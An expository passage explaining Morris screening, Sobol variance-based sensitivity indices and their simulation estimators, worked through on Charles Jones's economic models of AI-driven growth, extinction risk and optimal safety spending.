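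With two inputs this ball is a disc that covers 79% of the square, and with three it fills 52% of the cube, as American Scientist's *An Adventure in the Nth Dimension* works out. For k inputs, the volume formulas that Cook (2021), in *Box in ball in box in high dimension*, sets out give a share of

π^(k/2) / (2^k × Γ(k/2 + 1)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share is 16% for five inputs, the number that Jones varied, and 0.25% for ten. Jones drew the inputs independently and uniformly, so volume is the same thing as probability here, and about 84% of the draws fall outside the ball. These are the combinations in which several inputs are far from the middle of their ranges at once, and they include many of the combinations that make zero spending the best choice.

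One-at-a-time analysis tries points along five lines, which have no volume, so the 16% overstates the share of the cube it explores. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of battery simulations, describes the same ratio for ten inputs as a "very generous upper bound". The smallest convex shape that contains the lines is also much smaller than the ball. It fills 1/k! of the cube for k inputs, or 0.8% for five.

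But ten million random points have no volume either. The geometry only identifies the combinations of inputs that one-at-a-time analysis can't reach, and the output may do nothing unusual there. If a model is additive, meaning its output is a sum of separate functions of each input, one-at-a-time results are enough to work out the output everywhere, including at the corners. The geometric argument matters for growth-versus-extinction models because they aren't additive. Their inputs multiply and divide each other, and thresholds such as the one for zero spending can switch off an input's effect.

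### Morris's method

In *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, the statistician Max Morris (1991) proposed running many small experiments that change one input at a time, each starting from a different random point instead of a single baseline. These experiments are meant for screening, which means finding the few inputs that matter in a model with many.

The procedure has four steps:

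1. Scale each of the k inputs to run from 0 to 1 and allow it only p evenly spaced values, so that the possible combinations form a grid. With p = 4, the values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
2. Pick a random starting point on the grid and run the model there.
3. Change one input by a fixed step Δ and run the model again. Without going back to the start, change a second input, then a third, in random order, until every input has moved once. This path is a trajectory.
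4. Repeat from new starting points until there are r trajectories, usually between 10 and 50.

A common choice for the step is Δ = p / [2(p−1)], which is two-thirds of the range when p is 4. Each step gives one elementary effect, the change in the output divided by the size of the step:

d_i = [ f(X₁, …, X_i + Δ, …, X_k) − f(X₁, …, X_k) ] / Δ.

A trajectory needs k + 1 runs and gives k elementary effects, one for each input. Measuring each effect with a separate pair of runs would take 2k runs, but in a trajectory most runs both end one step and begin the next. An experiment with r trajectories takes r(k + 1) runs, so screening Jones's five inputs with 20 trajectories would take 120. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), a test of software that simulates the human body, used 20 trajectories for seven inputs, for a total of 160 simulations.

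Each input then has r elementary effects, taken at different settings of the other inputs. Morris summarised them with their mean, μ, and their standard deviation, σ. A large μ, positive or negative, means the input matters. A small σ means the input has much the same effect everywhere. A large σ means the effect depends on the input's own starting value, on the other inputs, or on both, but σ does not show which.

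Positive and negative effects cancel in μ, so an important input can have a mean close to zero. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, added μ*, the mean of the effects' absolute values. Their method also generates between 500 and 1,000 trajectories and keeps the ten that are most spread out. This covers the grid better than using the first ten generated, without any extra runs of the model.

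### An input whose effect changes sign

Jones's 2023 paper has a good example of effects that cancel. Jones recalculated the risk cutoffs for a singularity after giving more weight to the future by lowering ρ − b, the discount rate minus the birth rate, from 1% to −0.45%. In the table, the cutoffs are fractions and the whole fall in ρ − b is one step, so each elementary effect is the difference between two cutoffs.

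| Case | Cutoff at ρ − b = 1% | Cutoff at ρ − b = −0.45% | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01, mortality unchanged | 0.934 | 0.910 | −0.024 |
| γ = 1.01, mortality halved | 0.951 | 0.992 | +0.041 |
| γ = 2, mortality unchanged | 0.071 | 0.031 | −0.040 |
| γ = 2, mortality halved | 0.304 | 0.912 | +0.608 |
| γ = 3, mortality unchanged | 0.026 | 0.009 | −0.017 |
| γ = 3, mortality halved | 0.269 | 0.910 | +0.641 |

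The six effects add up to 1.209, so μ is 0.20. Their absolute values add up to 1.371, so μ* is 0.23. The two means are close because the positive effects at γ = 2 and γ = 3 are so large. With γ fixed at 1.01, only the effects of −0.024 and +0.041 would remain, and μ would be less than 0.01 even though each effect is several times that size.

A mean of +0.20 suggests that people who care more about the future should accept more extinction risk. That is true in the three cases where AI halves mortality and false in the other three. When AI leaves mortality alone, the cutoff for a singularity is

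p* = 1 / (1 + (γ−1)v) × 1 / (1 + (γ−1)g₀ / (ρ − b + m)),

where g₀ is the 2% growth expected without AI. At γ = 2, the first fraction is the seventh of the maximum utility that people today still lack, and the second is the part of it that ordinary growth would fail to supply. That part falls from 1/2 at the higher discount rate to 0.22 at the lower one, because the later centuries, when ordinary growth has already made people rich, now count for much more. A singularity brings those riches forward, and a patient planner will not risk much for a head start. As ρ − b + m approaches zero, so does the cutoff.

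At the higher discount rate, halving mortality makes a steady stream of utility worth a third more. At the lower rate, it makes the same stream worth 11 times as much, because the rate at which future utility shrinks, ρ − b + m, falls from 0.55% to 0.05% a year. A planner would accept a risk of up to 1 − 1/11, or 91%, for that benefit alone, which accounts for nearly all of the cutoff at γ = 2 and γ = 3. A lower discount rate therefore makes the planner accept less risk from an AI that only makes people richer, but much more from one that also lengthens their lives.

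The order of the steps in a trajectory determines which of these effects it measures. Suppose a trajectory starts at γ = 3 with the higher discount rate and unchanged mortality, where the cutoff is 0.026. Lowering the discount rate first reduces the cutoff to 0.009, and halving mortality then raises it to 0.910. Halving mortality first raises the cutoff to 0.269, and lowering the discount rate then raises it to 0.910. The elementary effect of the discount rate is therefore −0.017 in the first order and +0.641 in the second. Morris's method randomizes the order, so it can sample either effect.

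The same twelve cutoffs also give elementary effects for mortality and curvature. For γ, the step here runs from 1.01 to 3.

| Input and step | Number of effects | μ | μ* | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature, γ: 1.01 to 3 | 4 | −0.64 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Mortality: unchanged to halved | 6 | +0.39 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| ρ − b: 1% to −0.45% | 6 | +0.20 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Curvature ranks as the most important input and the discount rate as the least, though none is negligible. Curvature and mortality each have effects of only one sign, so μ and μ* are the same size for each. The standard deviations of the effects are large for all three inputs. Each input moves between only two values, so this spread can't come from the input's own starting point and must come from interactions with the other inputs.

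The ranking depends on how far each input moves. Jones chose −0.45% because it brings the rate at which utility shrinks close to zero while keeping welfare finite. If ρ − b fell only to zero, Jones's equation would give the discount rate a μ* of about 0.09 instead of 0.23.

### What screening can rule out

*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) describes how Morris's method sorts inputs into three groups: those with negligible effects, those with large effects that are roughly the same everywhere, and those with large effects that vary. The negligible group is the most useful in practice. An input whose μ* is close to zero hardly changed the output at any of the settings tried, so the analyst can fix it at a convenient value and concentrate on the others.

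Campolongo and colleagues tested this on a model of how a sulphur gas from the oceans reacts in the atmosphere. The model had 56 uncertain inputs, and each run took between one and five minutes. Ten trajectories took 570 runs, or about ten hours to two days of computing. The researchers then used a method that takes more computing to measure the combined effect of the 14 inputs that looked least important. Together, those inputs contributed less than 1% of the variance in each of the model's five outputs.

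Screening can also correct a ranking that depends on one baseline. In a chapter of Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Sensitivity Analysis of Model Output* (2005), Alison Tomlin ranked the reactions in a model of pollution from flames. When Tomlin changed each reaction rate by 10% from its usual value, one reaction ranked 69th. In a Morris analysis that used the full range of each rate, it ranked third. Another reaction fell from 10th to 55th. The step sizes also differed between the two methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline. Third place may not be right either. In a separate set of random draws, the rate of the reaction that rose to third had a correlation of only 0.04 with the pollution, compared with 0.79 for the top-ranked reaction. Either its effect is far from linear or ten trajectories were too few to rank it reliably.

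A small number of trajectories can also miss an input's effect entirely. If an input matters in only 5% of settings, ten independent random starts have a 60% chance of missing all of those settings, and fifty have an 8% chance. This is a concern for models with thresholds. If the hazard range in Jones's simpler model extended to the most pessimistic estimates, around 40% a year, most elementary effects of γ would be exactly zero. An analyst might then fix γ even though it would be decisive at low hazards.

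For the inputs that survive screening, μ* gives an order of importance but not shares of the variance. Take the model Y = 3X₁ + X₂, where both inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The elementary effects are always 3 for X₁ and 1 for X₂, so μ* is three times as large for X₁. But variance scales with the square of the coefficient, so X₁ contributes nine times as much variance as X₂, or 90% of the total. Interactions make μ* even harder to convert into variance shares, because an interaction between two inputs adds to the μ* of both.

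One test by Campolongo and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. They divided the nine inputs of a standard test function into three groups and compared each group's μ* with its total-order index, the expected share of variance that would remain if every input outside the group were known.

| Group | μ* | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong inputs | 7.95 | 0.995 |
| Three weak inputs | 1.06 | 0.010 |
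| Three very weak inputs | 0.71 | 0.001 |

The groups rank in the same order in both columns. But the strong group's μ* is about 7 times the weak group's, while its total-order index is about 100 times as large. Reading μ* as a share would attribute 18% of the total to the two weaker groups, which account for about 1% of the variance. In another test, where each group mixed strong and weak inputs, μ* ranked the groups slightly differently from the total-order index.

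*Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) notes that μ* often ranks inputs much as the total-order index does, but that nobody had proved a formal link between them. The evidence is mostly experimental. For a test function with 20 inputs, Campolongo and colleagues found that μ* from 210 runs was roughly proportional to total-order indices estimated from 21,504 runs.

For a slow model, that reduction in runs can determine whether an analysis is possible. *Screening important inputs in models with strong interaction properties* (Saltelli, Campolongo and Cariboni, 2009) later introduced a design whose runs can be used for screening and, if there are enough of them, for estimating variance-based measures too. Jones's models don't need the reduction, because a computer can evaluate their formulas millions of times. Larger economic models of AI are better candidates for screening. Epoch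 AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a website for Tom Davidson's model of how quickly AI could transform the economy, offers results from 10,000 random draws of the inputs. It also includes an analysis of which inputs matter most, which Epoch AI calls "superficial".

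## Sobol indices and what they measure

Sobol indices measure the share of a model's output variance that each input causes. Morris's method can rank the inputs but can't measure these shares. *Higher order Sobol' indices*, by Owen, Dick and Chen (2013), calls the indices the standard way to measure the importance of a model's inputs and traces the mathematics to a 1948 paper by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. The Soviet mathematician Ilya Sobol reached the same result in a different way in 1969 and later based the indices on it.

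### Splitting the output into parts

Sobol's method rewrites the output Y = f(X₁, …, X_k) as a sum:

Y = f₀ + Σ f_i(X_i) + Σ f_ij(X_i, X_j) + … + f_12…k(X₁, …, X_k).

The constant f₀ is the mean of Y. Each single-input term is

f_i(X_i) = E[Y | X_i] − f₀,

where E[Y | X_i] is the mean of Y at a given value of X_i while all the other inputs vary. The term therefore gives the distance that the mean moves when an analyst learns X_i. Each pair term is

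f_ij(X_i, X_j) = E[Y | X_i, X_j] − f_i − f_j − f₀,

which is whatever the two inputs do together beyond the sum of their separate effects. Larger groups follow the same pattern: take the mean of Y given those inputs and subtract every smaller term. Five inputs produce 31 terms besides the constant, of which 5 are singles and 10 are pairs.

Jones's papers contain no Sobol indices, but the variance of T*, the best number of years to run the AI, can be split by hand because there are only four values. Each combination of curvature and hazard has a probability of one quarter.

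| | h = 1% | h = 2% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Mean | 22.25 | 0 | 11.125 |

The constant is 11.125 years. Fixing γ at 1 raises the mean to 20 years, so the γ term is +8.875 at γ = 1 and −8.875 at γ = 2. The hazard term is +11.125 at 1% and −11.125 at 2%.

If the model were additive, adding these numbers would reproduce the whole table. For γ = 1 and h = 1%, the sum is 11.125 + 8.875 + 11.125 = 31.125 years, but the true value is 40. For γ = 2 and h = 2%, the sum is a meaningless −8.875 years. The pair term makes up the difference, adding 8.875 years in those two cases and subtracting 8.875 in the other two.

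The variances of the terms add up to the variance of Y, provided the inputs are independent. Each term averages to zero when any one of its own inputs varies and the rest stay put. Now take two different terms. At least one input must appear in one of them but not in the other. As that input varies, the term that contains it averages to zero while the other stays constant, so their product averages to zero as well. The two terms are therefore uncorrelated, and

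Var(Y) = Σ V_i + Σ V_ij + … + V_12…k,

where each V is the variance of one term. In the T* example each term takes two equally likely values at the same distance from zero, so its variance is the square of that distance: 78.8 for γ, 123.8 for the hazard and 78.8 for the pair. They add up to 281.3. Calculating the variance directly from the four values gives the same answer.

Only one such split exists for a given model and set of distributions, as Panin (2019) sets out in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*. The split works for any independent inputs, including binary ones, as long as the variance of Y is finite. Expected welfare with unbounded utility, for example, can fail that condition. If the inputs are correlated, the proof that the variances add up no longer holds.

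### First-order and total-order indices

The first-order index of an input is the variance of its own term as a share of the total:

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y).

For T* it is 78.8/281.3 = 0.28 for γ and 123.8/281.3 = 0.44 for the hazard. The remaining 0.28 is the interaction.

The total variance of Y is the variance of E[Y | X_i] plus the average variance that remains once X_i is known. The same index is therefore also

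S_i = 1 − E[Var(Y | X_i)] / Var(Y),

the expected share of the variance that an analyst would remove by learning X_i exactly. Fort, Klein and Rachdi (2018), in *New sensitivity analysis subordinated to a contrast*, explain this as an improvement in prediction. Someone who knows neither input and wants the smallest average squared error should guess the mean, 11.125 years. The average squared error is then the variance, 281.3. After learning the hazard, the same person would guess 22.25 years at 1% and zero at 2%. The average squared errors would be 315.1 and 0, or 157.5 on average, which is 44% less than before.

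One of those two findings, that the hazard is 1%, raises the variance of the prediction from 281 to 315, because it rules out the two cases in which γ makes no difference. Learning instead that γ = 1 would raise it to 400. A first-order index averages over everything a study might find, so even good research on an input with a high index can leave people less sure of the answer.

The total-order index assigns an input its share of every interaction as well. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) credits the name to a 1996 paper by Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli. Its definition is

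ST_i = E[Var(Y | X_~i)] / Var(Y),

where X_~i means every input except X_i. This is the expected share of the variance that would remain if an analyst knew all the inputs but one. Knowing all the others removes every term that does not contain X_i, so what remains is the sum of all the terms that do. With three inputs, the total-order index of X₁ is S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃.

In the T* example, the total-order index is 0.28 + 0.28 = 0.56 for γ and 0.44 + 0.28 = 0.72 for the hazard. The figure for γ also follows directly from the definition. Once the hazard is known, the remaining variance due to γ is either 315.1 or 0, depending on the hazard's value, and the average of 157.5 is 56% of the total variance of 281.3.

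The two total-order indices sum to 1.28 because both include the pair term. An interaction among three inputs would count three times. For independent inputs, first-order indices sum to at most 1 and total-order indices sum to at least 1, with equality only for an additive model (Mohammadi, Challenor and Prieur, 2022, *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R*). A pie chart of total-order indices would therefore be misleading. The difference between an input's total-order and first-order indices is more informative because it gives the share of the variance that the input affects only in combination with others.

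Unlike the one-at-a-time results for T*, these indices don't depend on a baseline. Averaged over the four cases, the hazard matters somewhat more than curvature by either index, and more than a quarter of the variance comes from the interaction between the two.

### When the inputs multiply each other

In Jones's safety-spending model, spending is worthwhile when its effectiveness times the willingness to pay exceeds 1. Jones approximates this quantity as φ × p0 × ξ × T × V times a discount factor. When the inputs are independent, the Sobol indices of a product have exact formulas.

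Let Y = X₁ × X₂ × … × X_k, where X_i has mean μ_i and variance τ_i², and let M be the product of the means. The ratio c_i² = τ_i²/μ_i² is the squared coefficient of variation, which measures an input's spread relative to its mean.

1. When X_i is known, the mean of Y is X_i times the means of the other inputs. The variance of this quantity is V_i = c_i² × M².
2. The mean of X_i² is μ_i²(1 + c_i²). Since the inputs are independent, the mean of Y² is M² × Π(1 + c_j²), where Π means the product over all the inputs.
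3. Subtracting the squared mean gives Var(Y) = M² × [Π(1 + c_j²) − 1].

Dividing the first result by the third gives

S_i = c_i² / [Π(1 + c_j²) − 1].

Expanding Π(1 + c_j²) also shows the size of each interaction. A pair contributes c_i² × c_j², a group of three contributes the product of its three squared coefficients, and so on. An input's total-order index is its first-order index multiplied by (1 + c_j²) for each of the other inputs. The coefficients of variation therefore determine each input's importance in a product, as Owen and colleagues observe. Constant factors cancel, so it doesn't matter whether V is in dollars or years of consumption.

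We can apply the formula to safety spending by holding the discount factor fixed and ignoring, for now, that a longer period also leaves people with fewer years to live. The inputs φ, p0 and ξ are each uniform between 0 and some maximum b, with a mean of b/2 and a variance of b²/12, so each has a c² of 1/3 whatever its maximum. The period length T runs from 5 to 20 years, with a mean of 12.5 and a variance of 18.75, so its c² is 0.12. The value of life V runs from 90 to 270, so its c² is 0.083. The product of the (1 + c²) terms is (4/3)³ × 1.12 × 1.083 = 2.876, and the denominator is 1.876.

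| Input | c² | First-order index | Total-order index | Index after taking logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removable share, φ | 0.333 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Unmitigated risk, p0 | 0.333 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Effectiveness, ξ | 0.333 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Period length, T | 0.120 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Value of life, V | 0.083 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Sum before rounding | | 0.64 | 1.43 | 1.00 |

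The five first-order indices sum to 64% of the variance. Interactions account for the other 36%, with 29% from pairs, 6% from groups of three, and under 1% from larger groups. They arise because the output is a product of the five factors, so an extra unit of φ adds more when the other four are large.

Because of the interactions, learning several inputs together also removes more variance than their separate first-order indices add up to. As *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) explains, the first-order index of a group counts every term that involves only the group's members. The separate indices of φ, p0 and ξ sum to 0.53, but learning all three would remove 73% of the variance. Interactions account for an even larger share when more inputs are multiplied together. For a product of ten independent factors, each uniform on an interval starting at zero, the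 first-order indices would sum to only 0.20.

Three details of Jones's model change these numbers. First, T also affects discounting and remaining life. With Jones's discount rate and a remaining life of 40 − T years, the part of the product that depends on T has a c² of only 0.03, and the first-order index of T falls from 0.06 to 0.02.

Correcting the apparent mismatch of units in the model would remove the factor of T from the product. With the discount factor and remaining life still fixed, the first-order indices of φ, p0 and ξ would rise to 0.21 each, and the share of variance due to interactions would fall to 31%. The ranking of the remaining inputs would stay the same.

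The approximation of effectiveness matters more. The exact term, −log(1−ξ), rises steeply near the top of Jones's range, and its c² over the whole range is 0.86 instead of 0.33. With the exact term in the original five-factor product, ξ has a first-order index of 0.29 and a total-order index of 0.62, while φ and p0 each have a first-order index of 0.11. The three-way tie in the table therefore comes from the approximation, and the effectiveness of spending, ξ, is clearly the most important input in the exact version.

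All of these figures describe the product. The best share of GDP to spend is a different output and has its own indices.

### The same model on a different scale

Taking the logarithm of a product turns it into a sum:

log(φ × p0 × ξ × T × V) = log φ + log p0 + log ξ + log T + log V.

A sum has no interactions, so the 36% interaction share disappears. The inputs φ, p0 and ξ are each uniform from zero, so their logarithms each have a variance of exactly 1, whatever their maximums. Adding the variances of log T (0.146) and log V (0.095) gives a total of 3.24, so φ, p0 and ξ each have an index of 1/3.24, or about 0.31.

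Taking the logarithm of the product does not change the model or the input ranges. It does not change the decision either, because the product exceeds 1 exactly when its logarithm exceeds 0. The amount of interaction therefore depends on the scale of the output as well as on the model, so a figure such as "36% interaction" means little unless the scale is stated.

Transforming the output can also create interactions. Owen and colleagues point out that squaring an additive function introduces interactions between pairs of inputs, and that recording only whether the output passes a threshold may introduce interactions of every order.

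Some interactions remain under any change of scale. Jones reports the solution to the simpler model both as years of AI use and as consumption at the stopping point, which is 54.6, 1.57, 1 and 1 times today's level in the four cases. Years are proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so converting consumption to years is the same step as before, but here it reduces the interaction only a little.

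| Output | First-order index of γ | First-order index of h | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption at the stopping point | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Years of AI use, T* | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

At a hazard of 2%, both values of γ give the same output, but at 1% they give different outputs. Any strictly increasing transformation of the output preserves both the equality and the difference, so the effect of γ depends on the hazard on every such scale. The interaction in the safety-spending product reflects the units of the output, but this one is real because the hazard can make curvature irrelevant to the decision.

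The choice of scale also affects the comparison between inputs. The hazard is clearly ahead of curvature when measured in years, but the two are almost level when measured in consumption. *Using sparse polynomial chaos expansions for the global sensitivity analysis of groundwater* (2015) acknowledges that Sobol indices change under a logarithm but says that an input that matters on one scale should matter on the other. That is true of both of Jones's models, but it doesn't guarantee the same ranking. If V instead had a lognormal distribution, with a 90% chance of lying within a factor of 2.8 of its median, its c² would be about 0.49 and it would rank above φ in the product. It would rank below φ on the logarithmic scale, because the variance of its logarithm would be only 0.4, compared with 1 for log φ. The rankings differ because very large values dominate the variance of a product, and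 taking the logarithm gives values close to zero much more influence.

Variance shares can change under a strictly increasing transformation of the output, and statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. *An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias* (2026) takes it as a principle that a measure of effect size should stay the same under any strictly increasing transformation, since only the coordinate system has changed. Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014), in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments*, recommend invariant measures because transforming the output often makes estimates more accurate but, with other measures, can lead to wrong conclusions about the original output.

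That objection is strongest when the scale is chosen only for computational convenience. *Global Uncertainty-Sensitivity Analysis on Mechanistic Kinetic Models* (2019), a study of how nanoparticles form, found that taking logarithms of its outputs weakened the interactions until total-order and first-order indices were almost equal. But for one output, the surface area of the particles, the uncertainty intervals around the indices became too wide to support a firm conclusion.

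It seems reasonable for Sobol indices to depend on the output's scale when that scale has a meaning of its own. An error of ten years in T* differs in kind from a tenfold error in consumption, and someone who cares about one may not care about the other in the same proportion. For safety spending, the share of GDP is a natural scale because a government has to budget in those terms. A logarithmic scale wouldn't work for that share, because the best share is zero in a third of Jones's simulations and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

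### Deciding what to fix and what to study

According to *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020), total-order indices are suited to simplifying a model and first-order indices to choosing research. An analyst simplifying a model needs to know which inputs can safely take a fixed value, while someone planning research needs to know which input's value would be most useful to learn.

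A first-order index of zero is not enough to justify fixing an input. Mohammadi and colleagues use a standard test function that shows why:

Y = sin X₁ + 7 sin² X₂ + 0.1 × X₃⁴ × sin X₁,

with each input uniform between −π and π. X₃ appears only in the last term, where it multiplies sin X₁, which is as often negative as positive. Learning X₃ alone therefore leaves the mean of Y unchanged, and its first-order index is zero. Its total-order index is 0.24, because X₃ determines how strongly X₁ pushes the output up or down. The discount rate in Jones's richer model, whose effect on the risk cutoff also changes sign, behaves somewhat similarly.

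A total-order index of zero justifies fixing an input. *What about totals?* (Plischke and Borgonovo, 2013) describes this condition as necessary and sufficient for the output not to depend on the input. In practice, analysts accept a small value instead of zero, and the index indicates how large the resulting error is. In the safety-spending product, V has a total-order index of 0.12. If an analyst fixes V at its mean of 180, the average squared error is 12% of the variance, so the typical error is about 34% of the product's standard deviation. Fixing V at a value drawn at random from its range would double the average squared error. V has the lowest first-order index in the table, but treating it as known would still noticeably distort the results. T is a better candidate for fixing because its total-order index drops from 0.16 to about 0.05 once the calculation includes discounting and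 the lost years of life.

*A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016), which applies these methods to software testing, notes that ranking inputs by first-order index identifies the best one to study only if every input can be determined, and at the same cost. In the T* example, learning the hazard would remove 44% of the variance and learning γ would remove 28%, but if a study of γ cost half as much, it would remove more variance per dollar. Nobody can currently learn either value exactly, and a study that only narrows an input's range will usually remove less variance than the input's index suggests.

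If the second study can wait for the first result, it is better to study the hazard before γ, unless studying the hazard costs far more. If the hazard turned out to be 2%, the AI would stay off at either value of γ, so studying γ would waste money. If the hazard turned out to be 1%, γ would account for all the remaining variance, and its value would determine whether the AI is used for 4.5 years or 40. The first-order index of γ, 0.28, does not show this difference because it averages over both hazards.

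## Estimating the indices by simulation

An analyst can split the variance of T* by hand because there are only four cases, and can calculate the indices of a product with an exact formula. Neither method works for most outputs, including the best share of GDP to spend on safety, so the analyst has to estimate their indices from runs of the model.

To estimate the hazard's first-order index directly from the definition, an analyst could fix the hazard, average the output over 1,000 draws of the other inputs, and repeat this for 1,000 values of the hazard. That takes a million model runs for a single input. Pick-freeze sampling needs far fewer because it compares pairs of runs that share some inputs and differ in the rest.

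### Two matrices and their hybrids

For a model f with k inputs, the procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a table with N rows and 2k columns from the input distributions. The first k columns form matrix A and the rest form matrix B, so each row of either matrix is one complete set of inputs.
2. For each input i, copy A and replace its column i with column i of B. Call this hybrid matrix AB_i.
3. Run the model on every row of A, B and the k hybrids, which takes N(k + 2) runs.
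4. Calculate Var(Y) from the 2N outputs of A and B.
5. Estimate the indices of each input, where j numbers the rows:

S_i ≈ (1/N) × Σ f(B)_j × [f(AB_i)_j − f(A)_j] / Var(Y)

ST_i ≈ (1/2N) × Σ [f(A)_j − f(AB_i)_j]² / Var(Y)

Saltelli and colleagues published the first-order formula in 2010, and Michiel Jansen published the total-order formula in 1999. The R package described in *sensobol* (2021) uses both formulas by default.

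In the total-order formula, row j of A and row j of AB_i agree on every input except X_i. The average squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice the variance, so half the average squared difference between f(A) and f(AB_i) is the average variance that remains when only X_i is unknown. In the first-order formula, f(B) and f(AB_i) share only X_i, so the average of their product exceeds the squared mean of Y by V_i, the variance due to X_i alone. The runs f(B) and f(A) share no inputs, so their product averages to the squared mean, and subtracting it leaves V_i.

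One row can illustrate the formulas, using the safety-spending product φ × p0 × ξ × T × V without the discount factor. Suppose the row of A is (0.6, 1%, 0.5, 10, 200), which gives an output of 6.0, and the row of B is (0.2, 1.5%, 0.8, 15, 100), which gives 3.6.

| Input taken from B | Output of the hybrid row | First-order term | Total-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 2.0 | 3.6 × (2.0 − 6.0) = −14.4 | ½ × 4.0² = 8.0 |
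| p0 | 9.0 | +10.8 | 4.5 |
| ξ | 9.6 | +13.0 | 6.5 |
| T | 9.0 | +10.8 | 4.5 |
| V | 3.0 | −10.8 | 4.5 |

The exact variance of this product is 58.2. Dividing the terms for φ by it gives −0.25 and 0.14, while the true indices are 0.18 and 0.38. An estimate from a single row is almost useless, so the terms have to be averaged over many rows.

A small first-order index can come out negative because its terms have both signs, and when the true average is close to zero, the positive and negative terms may not quite cancel. Jansen's total-order terms are squares, so their average can't be negative. *Saltelli Algorithm*, a course note from North Carolina State University, gives both Jansen's formula and an older one that can produce negative estimates because it multiplies f(A) by f(AB_i) and subtracts the squared mean.

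*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2022) compares eight total-order formulas. It randomizes the test function, the number of inputs (3 to 100), the number of runs (10 to 1,000) and the input distributions, because the results of earlier comparisons depended heavily on the chosen test function. Jansen's formula was among the most accurate at both ranking inputs and recovering the true indices.

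### A test with known answers

The exact indices of the product make a good test of the code. The table lists them with the standard error of each estimate from 1,024 random rows, or 7,168 runs. These errors apply when Var(Y) is known and the code subtracts the mean output from f(B) before multiplying. Subtracting the mean reduces the noise. It doesn't change the expected estimate, because the bracket in the first-order formula averages to zero.

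| Input | Exact first-order index | Typical error | Exact total-order index | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ, p0 and ξ, each | 0.178 | 0.029 | 0.383 | 0.043 |
| Period length, T | 0.064 | 0.018 | 0.164 | 0.021 |
| Value of life, V | 0.044 | 0.015 | 0.118 | 0.016 |

A first-order estimate of 0.20 for φ would pass. An estimate of 0.62 would suggest that the code builds the hybrids backwards, by copying B and inserting one column of A, and so returns one minus the total-order index instead of the first-order index. Another check is to take the logarithm of the output, which should remove the interactions and make the two indices of each input agree to within the noise.

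With 100 rows, the typical error for V would be 0.05, which is larger than the index, so negative estimates would be common. Even 1,024 rows are too few to reliably separate the first-order indices of T and V.

### How many rows are enough

With random sampling, halving the error takes four times as many rows. A 95% interval of ±0.02 for the first-order index of φ requires about 8,200 rows, or 57,000 runs. Screening the same five inputs by Morris's method would take 120 runs.

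Quasi-random sequences, which place each new point in a gap left by the earlier ones, often do better than random sampling. In one dimension, a simple sequence starts with 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4, then the remaining eighths. Sobol designed a widely used sequence for many dimensions. With it, the estimation error for smooth models can shrink almost in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N. But Puy and colleagues cite evidence that random sampling may be more accurate when interactions among many inputs are important.

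SciPy's *sobol_indices* is a free Python function that carries out the whole procedure. It requires N to be a power of 2, because Sobol's sequence is most evenly spread at those lengths. An analyst who writes the code from scratch should draw all 2k columns from one sequence, because generating the same sequence twice would make A and B identical, and every index would come out as zero.

A bootstrap interval shows how precise the estimates are without new model runs. The analyst draws N of the existing rows with replacement, keeping each row's k + 2 outputs together, and recalculates the indices. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated values for each index form its interval. The method treats rows as independent, which quasi-random rows are not, so repeating the whole analysis with several differently randomized sequences is a safer check. A bootstrap also can't reveal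 a rare region of the input space that the sample missed.

N is large enough when doubling it no longer changes the conclusion. Harenberg, Marelli and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty quantification and global sensitivity analysis for economic models*, point out that nobody needs to know whether an index is 0.83 or 0.84. Ranking two inputs with similar indices requires much more precision than deciding to ignore an input whose index is near zero. As a starting point, SciPy's developers recommend at least 4,096 rows for three inputs, and more for complicated models.

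The sums of the indices provide a further check. If the first-order indices sum to clearly more than 1, or the total-order indices to clearly less than 1, N is too small or the code is wrong. In Mohammadi and colleagues' tutorial, the first-order indices of an additive function summed to 0.994 after 30,000 runs, where the exact sum is 1.

### Corners and the switch at γ = 1

Growth-versus-extinction models often have corner solutions, in which the best choice lies at the edge of the allowed range, such as never running the AI. The formula for T* doesn't include the lower limit of zero. At a hazard of 2% it gives −10 years for logarithmic utility and −1.5 years for γ = 2, and the code has to replace both with zero. Otherwise, the first-order index of γ in the four-case example falls from 0.28 to 0.13 and that of the hazard rises from 0.44 to 0.54.

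Corner solutions, where T* = 0, also waste runs. If the hazard is uniform between 0.1% and 40%, society runs the AI in about 4% of draws. Only roughly 40 of the 1,024 rows in A then have a positive T*, and the estimates depend on those rows.

At γ = 1, Jones's utility formula divides by zero, so the code must use the logarithmic version. Random draws almost never land exactly on 1, but an unscrambled Sobol sequence includes the midpoint of every range, which is 1 if γ runs from 0 to 2. Tom Houlden (2024), who summarized Jones's paper for non-economists and extended the model, avoided the problem by using 1.01 instead. This reduces the optimal time to run the AI at a 1% hazard from 40 years to 37.

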